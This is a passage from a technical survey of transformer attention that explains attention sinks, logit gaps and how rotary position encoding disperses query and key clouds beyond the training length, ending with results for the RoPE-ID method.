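The same shift applied to the queries does change attention. Adding $c$ to a query gives

$$(q + c) \cdot k_j = q \cdot k_j + c \cdot k_j$$

and the extra term now depends on the key. In the example with three tokens, adding (0, −2) to the query turns it into (1, 0). The dot products change from 2, 3 and −1 to 2, 1 and −1, and the weights from 0.318, 0.644 and 0.038 to 0.620, 0.306 and 0.074. The first token now receives the most attention.

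Only the second key has a component along $c$, and the shift multiplies $e^{\text{logit}}$ for that key by $e^{-2/\sqrt{2}}$, or about 0.24. The factor would be the same for any other query shifted by the same vector. In the earlier split, the mean query produced this preference, which all queries share.

*Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (2026) builds such a preference directly into the model. Each head computes one number from each token's input vector and adds it to that token's logit for every query. During training, these numbers came to approximate each token's average logit across queries, more closely in deeper layers. A standard head without RoPE already has a term of this kind, $\mu_q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$, if its mean query $\mu_q$ is not zero.

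The negative average also depends on this displacement of the queries. The average dot product over all pairs is $\mu_q \cdot \mu_k$, where $\mu_k$ is the mean key. If the queries were scattered evenly around the origin, $\mu_q$ would be zero, and so would the average, wherever the keys were. The negative average therefore implies that the queries share a direction. This shared direction affects attention, although the position of the keys along it is arbitrary without RoPE.

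### RoPE gives the origin a meaning

RoPE turns each pair of channels around the origin, so a vector's position relative to the origin affects where it ends up. Suppose a model adds $c$ to every key before the rotation. For a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$, one pair of channels then adds

$$q^{\top} R\big(\omega(n-m)\big)\, c$$

to the dot product. This term depends on the distance between the two tokens, so it is no longer the same for every key.

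Take one pair with $\omega = 0.5$, a query of (1, 0) and three keys, all (0, 0). Every logit is zero, so each key gets a third of the attention. Now add $c = (-1, 0)$ to every key.

| Distance from query to key | Added without RoPE | Weight without RoPE | Added with RoPE | Weight with RoPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.33 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.33 | −0.54 | 0.27 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.53 |

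Without RoPE the shift has no effect. With RoPE the farthest key gets more than half the attention, although the three keys were identical before the rotation. For the same reason, a key bias added before the rotation is no longer redundant.

A shift matters more in channels that rotate faster. With $\theta = 10{,}000$ and 128 channels, the slowest pair turns by only 6.6 degrees over 1,000 tokens. If the query and $c$ point in the same or opposite directions in that pair, the added term changes by less than 1% over that distance, so nearly all of it cancels in the softmax. Over 8,000 tokens, the pair turns by 53 degrees and the term shrinks by 40%. In the fastest pair, the term changes noticeably from one token to the next.

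Subtracting one vector from all the keys after RoPE has rotated them doesn't change the attention weights, because no further rotation follows. *MagicPIG* can therefore centre rotated keys without changing the weights it estimates. Subtracting the average key before the rotation would generally change the weights.

In a RoPE model, the average query-key dot product depends on the distance between the query and the key. Adding the same constant to every dot product doesn't change the softmax output, but differences in the average between distances do affect attention. At distances where the average is lower, a key must match the query's content more closely to receive the same weight.

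Wertheimer and colleagues found that the average query-key cosine was lower after the rotation than before it, and that it did not start rising until inputs exceeded the training length, which is 2,000 tokens for OLMo and 8,000 for the other two models. Average dot products showed broadly the same trend, with more noise. The rotation leaves the dot product unchanged when a query and a key are at the same position, so a lower average must come from pairs at other distances, provided the query and key clouds stay much the same throughout the text. This suggests that keys near the query have higher dot products than many of the more distant ones, which fits what Mazaré and colleagues saw for recent keys.

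Wertheimer and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the model places its clouds so that RoPE pushes them further apart. This fits the data, but a general preference for recent tokens could produce the same drop.

### Which readings of "queries avoid keys" survive

A negative dot product does not by itself keep a query from attending to a key, as the worked examples with negative logits have shown. Wertheimer and colleagues' statement that "queries avoid attending to most keys via negative dot products" is therefore wrong if taken literally. If a query has 100 keys and every logit is −5, each key gets 1% of the weight, just as it would if every logit were 5. If one key's logit rises to −1, that key gets 36%.

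Park and colleagues make a related mistake about large weights. They argue that a sink key can receive a high score only if it is as parallel as possible to the queries, and they prove a lower limit on the cosine between a query and a key that receives a weight $w$. For a query of length 1, very many keys and squared key lengths below $M$, the limit is

$$\frac{-\log(1-w)}{2M} - 1$$

With $M = 1$ and half the attention on one key, the cosine only has to exceed −0.65. For longer keys, the limit is closer to −1. So under the theorem, a key can receive much of the attention while pointing away from the query, as the second key did in the shifted example.

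The idea that matching pairs lie at right angles describes some heads well, but a dot product of zero is not a special threshold among ordinary keys. A key with a dot product of −5 stands out among keys at −20 as clearly as a key at zero does among keys at −15.

Some narrower readings still hold. Queries can favor some keys over others as a group, because a shared query direction raises or lowers the logits of particular keys for every query. In *Q-Filters*, the keys that extend furthest away from the queries along $u$ have the lowest average logits, and moving the origin for the keys doesn't change this ranking. In models with RoPE, the average logit can also vary with distance, so queries can favor some distances over others.

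Negative dot products can reduce the attention weight on most keys if another key does not share their displacement. Shifting the logits leaves the softmax output unchanged only if every logit shifts by the same amount. If most keys are displaced so that their logits are about −5, and one key stays near the origin with a logit of about zero, that key gets about 150 times the weight of any other. The sink key in many heads appears to be such an exception.

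## How the sink token captures attention by default

In a head with a sink, the sink key has a higher logit than almost every other key. Softmax therefore gives the sink most of the weight unless another key matches the query well enough to have a comparable logit.

### The mechanism in numbers

Suppose a head compares one query with 1,000 keys. The sink key has a logit of 0, and the other 999 keys each have a logit of −8. The sink contributes $e^0 = 1$ to the softmax denominator. Each ordinary key contributes $e^{-8}$, or 0.000335, and together the 999 contribute 0.335. The sink's weight is therefore 1/1.335, or 75%, and each ordinary key gets 0.025%.

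If one of the 999 keys matches the query, its logit rises and it takes weight from the sink:

| Logit of the matched key | Matched key | Sink | Other 998 keys | Matched key if there were no sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 (no match) | 0.03% | 75% | 25% | 0.1% |
| −4 | 1.4% | 74% | 25% | 5.2% |
| −2 | 9.2% | 68% | 23% | 29% |
| 0 | 43% | 43% | 14% | 75% |
| 2 | 85% | 11% | 4% | 96% |

A key with a logit of −4 gets 55 times the weight of an ordinary key, but still only 1.4% of the total. A key's logit has to be within a few units of the sink's to affect the head's output much.

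Wertheimer and colleagues say that when a head retrieves information, it borrows attention weight from the sink. In their attention maps of three Llama 3 heads, the sink remained clearly visible even while the heads attended to other tokens.

The sink's share also depends on the length of the text. With 7,999 ordinary keys at −8 instead of 999, the sink's weight falls to 27%, although no logit has changed. In general, with $n$ ordinary keys and a logit gap of $g$, the sink's weight $w$ is

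$$w = \frac{1}{1 + n e^{-g}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad g = \ln n + \ln\frac{w}{1-w}$$

The gap must therefore grow with the logarithm of the input length. To keep 75% of the attention on the sink, the gap must be 8.0 with 999 ordinary keys, 10.1 with 7,999 and 12.9 with 127,999. RoPE makes this harder on inputs beyond the training length because it narrows the gap.

Ordinary logits also vary, and softmax gives the highest ones disproportionately large weights. If the logits follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the ordinary keys together get as much weight as if every logit were $\sigma^2/2$ above the mean. With a standard deviation of 2, an average gap of 8 between the sink's logit and the ordinary logits has the same effect as a uniform gap of 6, and the sink's weight among 999 ordinary keys drops from 75% to 29%.

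### Gaps in Llama 3.1

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *SinkRouter*, present a method that saves time by skipping heads whose attention rests on the sink. They measured attention weights in Llama 3.1 8B on 500 samples from LongBench and grouped the results by how much weight the first token received. Taking logarithms of the ratios between weights gives the differences between logits:

| Sink's weight | Above a key of average weight, 8,000 tokens | Same, 16,000 tokens | Same, 64,000 tokens | Above the strongest other key, 8,000 tokens | Same, 64,000 tokens |
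|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.4 | 8.6 | 9.3 | 10.7 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| About 0.6 | 9.4 | 10.0 | 11.5 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| About 0.8 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 12.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

The gaps in the worked example are thus realistic. If anything, the table understates the gap between the sink and a typical key, because a few strong keys pull up the average weight. The gap grows with length because of how Liu and colleagues grouped the data. If the sink's weight stays at 0.4, the average weight of the other keys must fall as their number grows.

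The last two columns show that the strongest competitor received between 2% and 4% of the weight at every length, hundreds or thousands of times as much as the average key. Real heads therefore differ from the worked example, in which all unmatched keys are equal. Even when a head puts most of its weight on the sink, a modest change in the logits of a few other keys is usually enough to shift most of the weight to them.

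### Is the key responsible?

The sink token could get its attention weight from its key, its value or its position at the start of the text. In *Beyond the Sink Token*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities in four vision-language models (language models that also accept images). They studied a sink that was a text token from the chat template, placed before the image and usually first in the input.

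They blocked attention to the original sink and copied either its key or its value to another template token. They then measured the attention that token received from the last prompt token, averaged over all heads in the final third of the layers. The ranges cover two sets of 240 questions.

| Model | No copying | Sink's key copied | Sink's value copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.09–0.10% | 76–77% | 0.07–0.09% |
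| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.06% | 42–47% | 0.01% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.5% | 15–16% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.03% | 3–5% | 0.06–0.07% |

When Zhu and colleagues copied the sink's key to another token, attention shifted to that token in all four models, though only weakly in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. A token does not need to be at the start of the text to attract attention. But they copied the keys after position encoding, so each copied key still carried the rotation for the sink's original position.

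### Three explanations of the higher logit

The logit gap has two parts, the sink's own logit and the average logit of the ordinary keys:

$$g = \frac{q \cdot k_s}{\sqrt d} - \frac{q \cdot \bar k}{\sqrt d}$$

Here $k_s$ is the sink key and $\bar k$ is the average of the ordinary keys after rotation. The gap can be large because the sink's logit is high, the other logits are low, or both.

Wertheimer and colleagues attribute the gap to the low logits of the other keys. They found that the first token's key in Llama 3 is unusually short, which places it near the origin. They argue that this makes its dot product with any query close to zero. The other keys' dot products are negative on average, so a value near zero is enough for the sink to get the most attention. They also plotted each key's average dot product with later queries, and the sink's was the highest. However, they divided all the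 values by the sink's, so the plot doesn't show whether the sink's logit is near zero.

One key can attract every query because a head's queries form a tight cloud, and a single key can easily point toward it. We don't need this short-key account to explain that.

The account also requires ordinary logits to be very low. In the earlier example with 128 dimensions, the average dot product of −16.2 corresponds to a logit of only −1.4. A sink token with a logit of zero would get less than 1% of the weight among 999 such keys. A gap of 8 between the sink's logit and the ordinary ones requires an average dot product of about −91. If the cosine between queries and keys is −0.2, both must have a length of about 21, roughly twice as long as in that example.

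Park et al. and Liu et al. also found that sink keys tend to be short, but they concluded the opposite, that a short key can get a high logit only by pointing toward the queries. In this alignment account, the gap comes from the sink's own logit.

Their argument doesn't account for the negative logits of the other keys. If those logits are −8, a key of length zero gets more attention than any of them because its logit is 0. Shortening a key moves its logit toward zero, which helps the sink if its cosine with the query is negative and hurts it if the cosine is positive. The length of the sink key therefore can't show which of the two accounts is right.

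Park and colleagues also prove that if a key points toward a query and the average key points away from it, the two keys must differ in direction. The theorem assumes that the key has a positive cosine with the query, so it isn't evidence that sink keys do. Its limit is also loose. If the key's cosine with the query is 0.5 and the average key's is −0.2, the theorem still allows a cosine as high as 0.76 between the two keys.

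### A key that hardly depends on the token

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain how a model can produce a reliable sink key from whatever token comes first. In the Llama and Qwen models they studied, one or two early blocks add enormous values, called massive activations, to a few channels of the first token's vector. Before each attention step, the model rescales every token's vector to a fixed length, which removes most of the differences between one first token and another.

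For example, suppose the first token's vector has 4,096 channels, two with values of 1,000 and the rest with values around 1. Rescaling the vector to a length of 64 reduces the two large values to about 45 and the others to about 0.045. An ordinary token's vector, with values around 1 in every channel, would stay about the same. The first token's own content is now about 22 times weaker than an ordinary token's, and its key depends almost entirely on the few rows of $W_K$ that correspond to the large channels. Sun and colleagues found that such keys typically occupy only one or two of a head's dimensions.

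On this constant-key account, a head has a sink if its queries lie closer to the fixed key than to the ordinary keys. If the queries are closer to the ordinary keys, or about equally far from both, no sink forms. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional map of one head of each kind. They made the map with t-SNE, which preserves neighbourhoods better than distances.

Even if the distances are accurate, they are also consistent with the short-key account. In the earlier example with 128 dimensions, a typical query is 10.6 from the origin but 16.1 from a typical key, so a key at the origin would also be closer to the queries than ordinary keys are.

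The three accounts overlap, but they make some different predictions:

| | Short key | Aligned key | Constant key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink's logit | Near zero, with either sign | Clearly positive | Higher than other logits, with either sign |
| Cosine of sink key with queries | Can take any value | Clearly positive | No fixed value |
| Effect of shortening the sink key | Almost none | Sink loses weight | Depends on the sign of its logit |
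| Keys of different first tokens | All short | All point toward the queries | Nearly identical |

### The sign of the sink's logit

Zhu and colleagues recorded the sign of the sink token's logit in nine vision-language models as they generated answers. They counted only heads that gave at least 20% of their attention to the image, or at least 20% to the question and answer options. The logit was negative in 0.1% to 2.1% of cases in eight of the models, and in 15.5% of cases in the ninth, LLaVA-1.5-7B.

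These heads were reading the input, so their queries would be expected to point away from the sink more than most. Zhu and colleagues also examined four of the models without selecting heads by what they were reading. Across the layers after the sink emerged, the sink's logit for the last prompt token was positive in 93% to 100% of cases.

If the sink key were short and its direction didn't matter, we would expect its logit to be positive about half the time. The results count against this strict version of the short-key account, at least in these models. But even a small logit such as 0.5 is positive, so the sign alone doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the sink's own logit.

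Liu and colleagues' method, which they calibrated on text, computes the cosine between the first token's key and each current query, then averages it over the query heads that share a set of keys. If the average exceeds a threshold, the method skips the whole group. In a calibration run with texts of 16,000 tokens, a threshold of 0.55 came closest to skipping 60% of heads, so most heads belonged to groups with an average cosine above 0.55. That is about six times the typical size of the cosine between random vectors in 128 dimensions. A positive cosine means a positive logit, so the sink's logit was probably positive in most heads here too.

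The cosine was also used to identify groups that give the first token more than 65% of their attention. In Llama 3.1 8B, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.773, where 1 is perfect. This is hard to interpret without knowing how common such groups are. If they made up 60% of all groups, random scores would give an area of 0.6.

### Shortening the sink key

A more direct test is to shorten the sink key and leave the other keys unchanged. If the sink's logit is near zero, this should barely change its attention weight. If its logit is 4.4, and 8 higher than the other keys' logits, shortening the key by 30% lowers the logit by 1.3 and cuts the sink's weight among 999 ordinary keys from 75% to about 44%.

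Zhu and colleagues shortened the sink token's key while the models answered questions, again only in heads that were reading the image or the text. They used a separate set of questions to choose how much to shorten it. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose by 2.4 percentage points in LLaVA-OneVision-7B and 0.6 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and fell by 0.3 in Gemma-3-4B. The gain in LLaVA-OneVision suggests that at least some of its sink logits are well above zero. The smaller changes in the other two models are less informative, because attention can shift without changing the answer.

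Some sink logits are far from zero. Zhu and colleagues did not edit any layer in which the sink's logit was above 50 or below −50 in more than 1% of cases. Five of the nine models had at least one such layer, usually among the first two.

### How closely the sink key follows the queries

Park and colleagues found that, in Llama 3.2 3B, the key least similar to the mean key in each head tends to point toward the mean query. That key is often the sink, which supports a positive cosine between the sink key and the mean query.

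Measurements by Zhu and colleagues suggest that the sink key is only partly aligned with the mean query. The average absolute cosine between queries and the sink key was 0.47 in LLaVA-OneVision-7B and 0.43 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, compared with 0.76 and 0.75 between queries and the mean query. If the sink key pointed in the same direction as the mean query, the two pairs of figures would match. Dividing the first pair by the second gives a cosine of about 0.6 between the sink key and the mean query, or an angle of 50 to 55 degrees. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the differences between individual queries are unrelated to the sink key.

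Zhu and colleagues also changed the keys of image and question tokens, one token at a time. Shifting a key in the direction of the mean query drew more attention to its token than shifting it equally far along its existing component in the sink direction. Sink keys therefore don't lie in the direction that would attract the most attention for their length.

The sink key's position relative to other keys also doesn't determine its position relative to the queries. The sink key need not point toward the queries, even though the average key points away from them and Chen and colleagues report cosines of −0.9 to −0.8 between the sink key and the average key. If the average key has a cosine of −0.2 with the mean query and −0.85 with the sink key, the cosine between the sink key and the mean query can be anywhere from −0.35 to 0.69.

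In some models, most ordinary keys don't point away from the sink key. About 96% of the keys of image and text tokens had a negative component along the sink key in LLaVA-1.5-7B, but only 4% to 7% did in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The sink's logit was positive in the large majority of cases in both models.

### How length and direction combine

The short-key and alignment accounts are compatible, because a short key can still have a sizeable positive logit if it aligns well with the query. Suppose a head has 128 dimensions, and its queries and ordinary keys all have length 20, with an average cosine of −0.1 between them. The sink key has length 5 and a cosine of 0.5 with the query. Dividing the dot products by √128 gives a logit of 4.4 for the sink and an average of −3.5 for the ordinary keys.

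| Case | Logit gap | Sink's weight among 999 ordinary keys |
|---|---|---|
| Sink aligned, ordinary keys negative | 8.0 | 74% |
| Sink at right angles to the query, ordinary keys negative | 3.5 | 3% |
| Sink aligned, ordinary keys at zero on average | 4.4 | 8% |

Neither part alone would give the sink much weight, but together they give it nearly three quarters, because the weight depends on the exponential of their sum. The lengths here are invented, and the proportions probably vary between heads. Measuring them would require the average logit of the sink and of the ordinary keys in the same heads, and none of these papers reports both.

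The evidence favors a combination of two causes. Sink keys are short but usually point partly toward the queries, and the negative logits of ordinary keys widen the gap between the sink's logit and theirs. Wertheimer and colleagues are probably right that negative logits help the sink, but the sink's own logit is not always negligible.

### How constant the sink key is

If a model always begins its input with the same special token, its sink key is the same for every text, because the causal mask prevents the first token from attending to later ones. Finding a constant key in such a model is therefore not evidence for the constant-key account.

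A stronger claim in this account is that different tokens end up with almost the same key. Sun and colleagues tested nearly the whole vocabulary of seven Llama and Qwen models in the first position. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of tokens developed massive activations there, though they rarely did so later in the text. In Llama 2 7B, the vectors of tokens with massive activations differed at first, but their cosine similarities to each other were close to 1 once those activations had appeared. This helps explain why Xiao and colleagues could replace the first four tokens with line breaks with little loss in performance.

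A model can form sinks without massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model that replaced the usual rescaling with a function that treats each channel separately. Its largest activation was 153, compared with 3,818 in the standard model, yet sinks were more common (61% against 46% by Gu and colleagues' measure). The constant-key account therefore describes one way to produce a dependable sink key, which many current models use. Sinks become rarer when heads have few dimensions, which fits the idea that a head needs enough dimensions to separate the sink key from the other keys.

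### Why attention to the sink does little

Attention to the sink adds little to a head's output because the sink's value vector is short. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) compared the lengths of value vectors in five Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. The sink's value vector was typically 5% to 30% of the median length in the same head.

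Liu and colleagues give a simple upper limit. If the sink receives at least $1-\delta$ of the weight, its value is at most $\varepsilon$ long and no other value is longer than $V$, then the output $o$ satisfies

$$\|o\| \le \varepsilon + \delta V$$

In the first worked example, the sink has 75% of the weight. If its value vector has length 0.1 and all the others have length 1, the output can have a length of at most about 0.33. It will usually be much shorter, because the ordinary value vectors point in different directions and partly cancel.

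Mudarisov and colleagues found a median cosine of about 0.1 between ordinary values in Llama and Mistral models. In all five models, the median cosine between the sink's value and ordinary values was between about −0.1 and −0.2. With cosines of 0.1 and −0.1, the output in the example has a length of about 0.09. Without a sink, averaging the 999 ordinary values equally would give an output of length 0.32. A matched key with 85% of the weight would contribute 0.85. The sink's value points slightly against the ordinary values, so it offsets a little of what they add.

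In Liu and colleagues' measurements, heads that gave the sink over 70% of their attention changed the current token's vector much less than heads that gave it under 30%. This held in most layers, though the first two behaved differently. Their method replaces the output of supposedly resting heads with zero. When it skipped about 60% of heads during generation, the average LongBench score fell from 50.6 to 49.9 in Llama 3.1 8B and hardly changed in the 70-billion-parameter version.

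The loss in accuracy was larger in Yi-9B-200K, another text model, which found the right passage 50.5% of the time, down from 59.5%. Some of that loss may come from skipping heads that weren't attending mostly to the sink, since the method uses the cosine to predict which heads to skip before it computes any attention weights.

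## What rotary position encoding does to the clouds on long inputs

A head's queries and keys form tight, separate clouds before RoPE rotates them. The rotation spreads both clouds out, and on inputs longer than the training length they begin to overlap. Wertheimer and colleagues argue that this overlap disables the attention sink, and that models with RoPE fail on long inputs because they lose it. Their measurements show the overlap clearly, but it is harder to tell whether the lost sink causes the failure, because other things go wrong at the same lengths.

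### From a cloud to an arc to a shell

RoPE rotates each token's vector in every pair of channels by an angle that depends on the token's position. A round cloud centred on the origin looks the same after any rotation, but a cloud away from the origin spreads out along a circle in each pair of channels.

If a pair of dimensions turns by 0.001 radians per token and every key is (1, 0) before the rotation, the first 100 keys cover an arc of about 6 degrees, so the cloud is still compact. The first 1,571 keys cover a quarter of the circle, and the first 6,283 cover all of it.

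Rotation preserves the length of every vector, so no single key moves closer to the origin. Only their average does. If the keys cover an arc of $\varphi$ radians, the average keeps this fraction of its original length:

$$\frac{|\sin(\varphi/2)|}{\varphi/2}$$

When rotation spreads a coordinate pair evenly over an arc, the length of its average is 0.90 of the pair's own length for a quarter circle, 0.64 for half a circle and 0 for a full one. Because the pairs turn at different speeds, the vectors scatter over a high-dimensional shell around the origin.

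Llama 3 8B has 64 pairs per head, numbered from 0, and its constant $\theta$ is 500,000. The next table shows the formula's results for four of these pairs at three text lengths.

| Pair | Tokens per full turn | 2,048 tokens | 8,192 tokens | 65,536 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 379 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 35 | 8,219 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 45 | 63,900 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 63 | 2.56 million | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

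Llama 3's training length is 8,192 tokens. *CoPE* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) points out that 29 of the 64 pairs, from pair 35 on, never complete a full turn within that length. At 65,536 tokens, 18 pairs still have not completed one, and the slowest has turned only 9 degrees. How far a cloud disperses on a text of that length therefore depends on which pairs its mean lies in.

The same effect complicates compression of the KV cache. *KV-COBRA* (Ha, Lee and Jeon, 2026) describes a method that stores each key along a fixed set of directions chosen for its head. The method compresses the keys before the rotation, because afterwards the directions in which a head's keys vary depend on position and no fixed set captures them.

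### The stable-rank theorem

Wertheimer and colleagues prove how far the dispersal goes in the limit of an infinitely long text. They consider an idealised cloud in which every vector is a multiple of one unit vector $v$, so its stable rank is 1. Let $\alpha_k^2$ be the share of $v$'s squared length that lies in rotation plane $k$. As the number of tokens $n$ grows, RoPE multiplies the stable rank by

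$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{\text{stable rank after RoPE}}{\text{stable rank before RoPE}} = \frac{2}{\max_k \alpha_k^2}$$

The factor lies between 2 and $d$, the number of dimensions.

The formula can be proved by tracking how rotation redistributes the vectors' squared length. Before the rotation, all of it lies along $v$. Over a long text, the vectors rotate through the full circle in each plane $k$ many times, which spreads that plane's share evenly over its two axes, giving each $\alpha_k^2/2$. The planes rotate at different speeds, so their movements are uncorrelated in the long run, and no direction that combines planes has a larger share than the strongest single axis. The strongest direction therefore has $\max_k \alpha_k^2/2$ of the total, which is unchanged because rotation preserves length. Dividing the total by the strongest direction's part gives the formula.

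With $d = 4$ there are two planes. If $v$ = (0.71, 0, 0.71, 0), each plane holds half of the squared length. Each of the four axes then gets a quarter, and the stable rank rises from 1 to 2/0.5 = 4, the highest value possible in four dimensions. If one plane holds all of the squared length, two axes get half each and the stable rank rises only to 2. If the planes hold three quarters and one quarter, it rises to 2.67.

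The theorem also assumes that the vectors' squared lengths change slowly along the text. Real keys may well jump in length from one token to the next, but this matters little because jumps unrelated to position average out over a long text. Only lengths that vary in step with the rotations would change the result. A more serious gap is that real clouds are not exactly one-dimensional. Wertheimer and colleagues expect a similar result for nearly one-dimensional clouds but have not proved it.

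The theorem doesn't involve the training length, so it doesn't explain why models break down near that length. The rotation speeds are fixed before training, and the arcs grow smoothly with every token. The proof also neglects leftover terms whose bound grows with $1/\sin\omega$, which is about 407,000 for the slowest pair in Llama 3. For that pair, the limit describes only texts much longer than 400,000 tokens.

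### Measurements in Llama 3

Wertheimer and colleagues ran Llama 3 on texts of up to about 65,000 tokens and compared its queries and keys just before RoPE's rotation ("without RoPE") and just after it ("with RoPE"). Both sets come from the same run of the unmodified model. Switching RoPE off would have disrupted every layer and produced vectors that the model never normally computes. The "without RoPE" attention weights are hypothetical, since no layer used them.

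After the rotation, the clouds were looser in longer texts. The first singular value, relative to its value before the rotation, fell slowly up to about 4,000 tokens and faster beyond 8,000. The rotation preserves the total squared length, so the stable rank rose as the first singular value fell. Within the training length, the clouds loosened without moving closer together, because the average query-key cosine began to rise only beyond that length. In a two-dimensional projection of one head in layer 21, the clouds were still separate at 4,096 tokens and completely mixed at 65,536.

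The sink's attention weight followed a similar course. It varied widely up to 8,000 tokens but showed no lasting decline, then fell sharply and decayed towards zero. The weight stayed roughly constant when calculated from the vectors before rotation, even though more and more keys were competing with the sink.

The largest dot product between a query and any key also rose steadily with length. The rotation is a more likely cause than the growing number of keys. A maximum over more keys tends to be higher by chance, but this would also have raised the maximum before the rotation, which stayed about the same over the same texts.

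The researchers also trained a 1-billion-parameter model on texts of 4,096 tokens, and its query-key cosines began to rise at about 4,096. The model's $\theta$ is 500,000, the same as Llama 3's, so the two models have practically the same range of rotation speeds. The turning point therefore depends on what the model learned in training, not just on the rotation speeds.

### Why the turning point lies near the training length

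If a query and key point in opposite directions in a pair of channels, that pair lowers the logit at short distances and raises it once RoPE has rotated them by more than 90 degrees relative to each other. *Beyond Real* (2025), a paper on a modified form of RoPE, notes that in some channels the cosine of the rotation angle first becomes negative beyond the training length.

In Llama 3, 22 of the 64 pairs turn by less than 90 degrees within the training length of 8,192 tokens. Pair 41 reaches 90 degrees at a distance of 7,031 tokens, and pair 42 at 8,631. The two pairs rotate at similar rates, but training texts contain distances at which pair 41 has changed sign, so the model can learn weights that allow for this. Training would not correct weights that rely on pair 42 keeping its sign.

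In *LeRoPE*, Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) let models learn the rotation speeds during training. In each model they analysed, one pair of dimensions came to dominate the positional part of the logits. Its contribution was negative or near zero at every distance within the training length and became positive beyond it. This pair rotated by 2.7 to 3.1 radians over the training length, slightly less than half a turn. That held for four model sizes trained on 2,048 tokens and for smaller models trained on 4,096 and 8,192.

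Without adjustment, these models broke down on longer texts even more sharply than models with ordinary RoPE. Karypis and colleagues slowed only the dominant pair on long texts, so that it never turned further than in training, and the rapid rise in perplexity disappeared. On the second half of texts twice the training length, perplexity was 8.97 with this change and 8.78 with a standard extension method applied to all pairs. In these models, most of the initial breakdown therefore came from a single pair of channels that changed sign.

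The result may not apply directly to ordinary RoPE. Models of the same size with fixed rotation speeds had no dominant pair, and their positional contributions were much smaller and spread over several pairs.

Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, predict a similar value from a theory of how training selects speeds. They prove that when the relevant tokens lie at most $W$ tokens apart, the most useful speed is $\pi/W$, the fastest at which a larger distance always means a larger angle from the starting point. In an experiment with artificial data, the speeds that small models relied on followed 3.02/$W$, close to the predicted 3.14/$W$. If $W$ is the training length, the best pair makes half a turn over that length, which is almost what the dominant pairs in *LeRoPE* did. Such a pair separates near from distant tokens well in training but becomes misleading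 just beyond the training length.

### Two criteria and RoPE-ID

Wertheimer and colleagues derive two requirements for a model to work beyond its training length. First, the query and key clouds must stay partly separate however long the text becomes. Otherwise their dot products eventually rise and compete with the sink's. Second, the clouds must reach their greatest overlap within the training length, so that longer inputs never produce a degree of overlap that was absent from training.

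Two simple changes to RoPE each achieve only one of two goals: keeping the query and key clouds apart, and stopping them from drifting beyond the training length. Rotating only half of each head's channels keeps the clouds apart in the other half, but the slow pairs among the rotating channels still drift beyond that length. Speeding up all pairs so that even the slowest completes a turn within the training length stops the drift, but then nothing keeps the clouds apart.

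RoPE-ID combines the two changes. It rotates half the channels, and the slowest pair of channels makes two full turns over a training length of 4,096 tokens. The fastest pair takes 32 tokens per turn, compared with about six in ordinary RoPE, because faster rotation would scramble information within very short stretches of text.

An optional temperature scaling multiplies the logits of a text of $n$ tokens by $(1 + 0.1\ln(n/4096))^2$ when $n$ exceeds 4,096. At 16,384 tokens the factor is 1.30, which widens a gap of 8 between the sink's logit and those of the other keys to 10.4. With four times as many keys, the gap would need to grow by only 1.4 to keep the sink's weight the same, so for a sink with a gap of 8, the scaling more than offsets the dilution from the added keys.

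To test RoPE-ID, the researchers trained models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each. They compared it with ordinary RoPE, the two partial changes, and YaRN, the strongest existing method they tried. YaRN modifies a model that has already been trained. It slows the rotation of the slow pairs so that a longer text stays within the angles seen in training, leaves the fastest pairs unchanged, and scales the logits. The next table gives average scores out of 100 on RULER, a set of artificial tasks such as finding a fact planted in a long text.

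| Method | 1B, 4k | 1B, 8k | 1B, 16k | 3B, 4k | 3B, 8k | 3B, 16k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 39.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 46.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| RoPE on half the channels | 43.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 51.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| High-frequency RoPE | 16.0 | 7.6 | 2.4 | 28.0 | 14.3 | 5.1 |
| YaRN | 40.2 | 35.6 | 30.3 | 43.9 | 45.1 | 40.1 |
| RoPE-ID, no temperature scaling | 39.2 | 29.7 | 14.3 | 44.9 | 37.5 | 22.0 |
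| RoPE-ID, temperature scaling | 39.2 | 35.6 | 30.8 | 44.9 | 43.4 | 42.0 |

With ordinary RoPE, both models scored zero on all eight fact-finding tasks at 8,000 tokens. With high-frequency RoPE, scores declined more slowly but were poor from the start. RoPE-ID with temperature scaling did about as well as YaRN, which had to know the length of the text in advance. In the larger model at 16,000 tokens, RoPE-ID led by almost two points on average, but that lead comes from one task, tracing the values of variables, where it scored 36.6 and YaRN scored 11.8. Without that task, the two averages would be practically equal.

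On the more natural tasks of LongBench, RoPE-ID with scaling scored higher than YaRN in the smaller model, by 15.8 to 14.1 at 16,000 tokens. In the larger model, YaRN scored higher, by 19.6 to 17.9. Ordinary RoPE scored 8.7 in the smaller model and 10.4 in the larger. These results show that a model can be trained to handle texts four times its training length without adjustment, but not that RoPE-ID is better than YaRN.

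The researchers varied one setting of the 1-billion-parameter model at a time, and these ablations suggest that RoPE-ID could perform even better. The next table shows results for different shares of rotating channels.

| Share of channels rotated | 4k | 8k | 16k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 46.3 | 35.1 | 2.2 |
| 1/4 | 41.6 | 38.8 | 36.4 |
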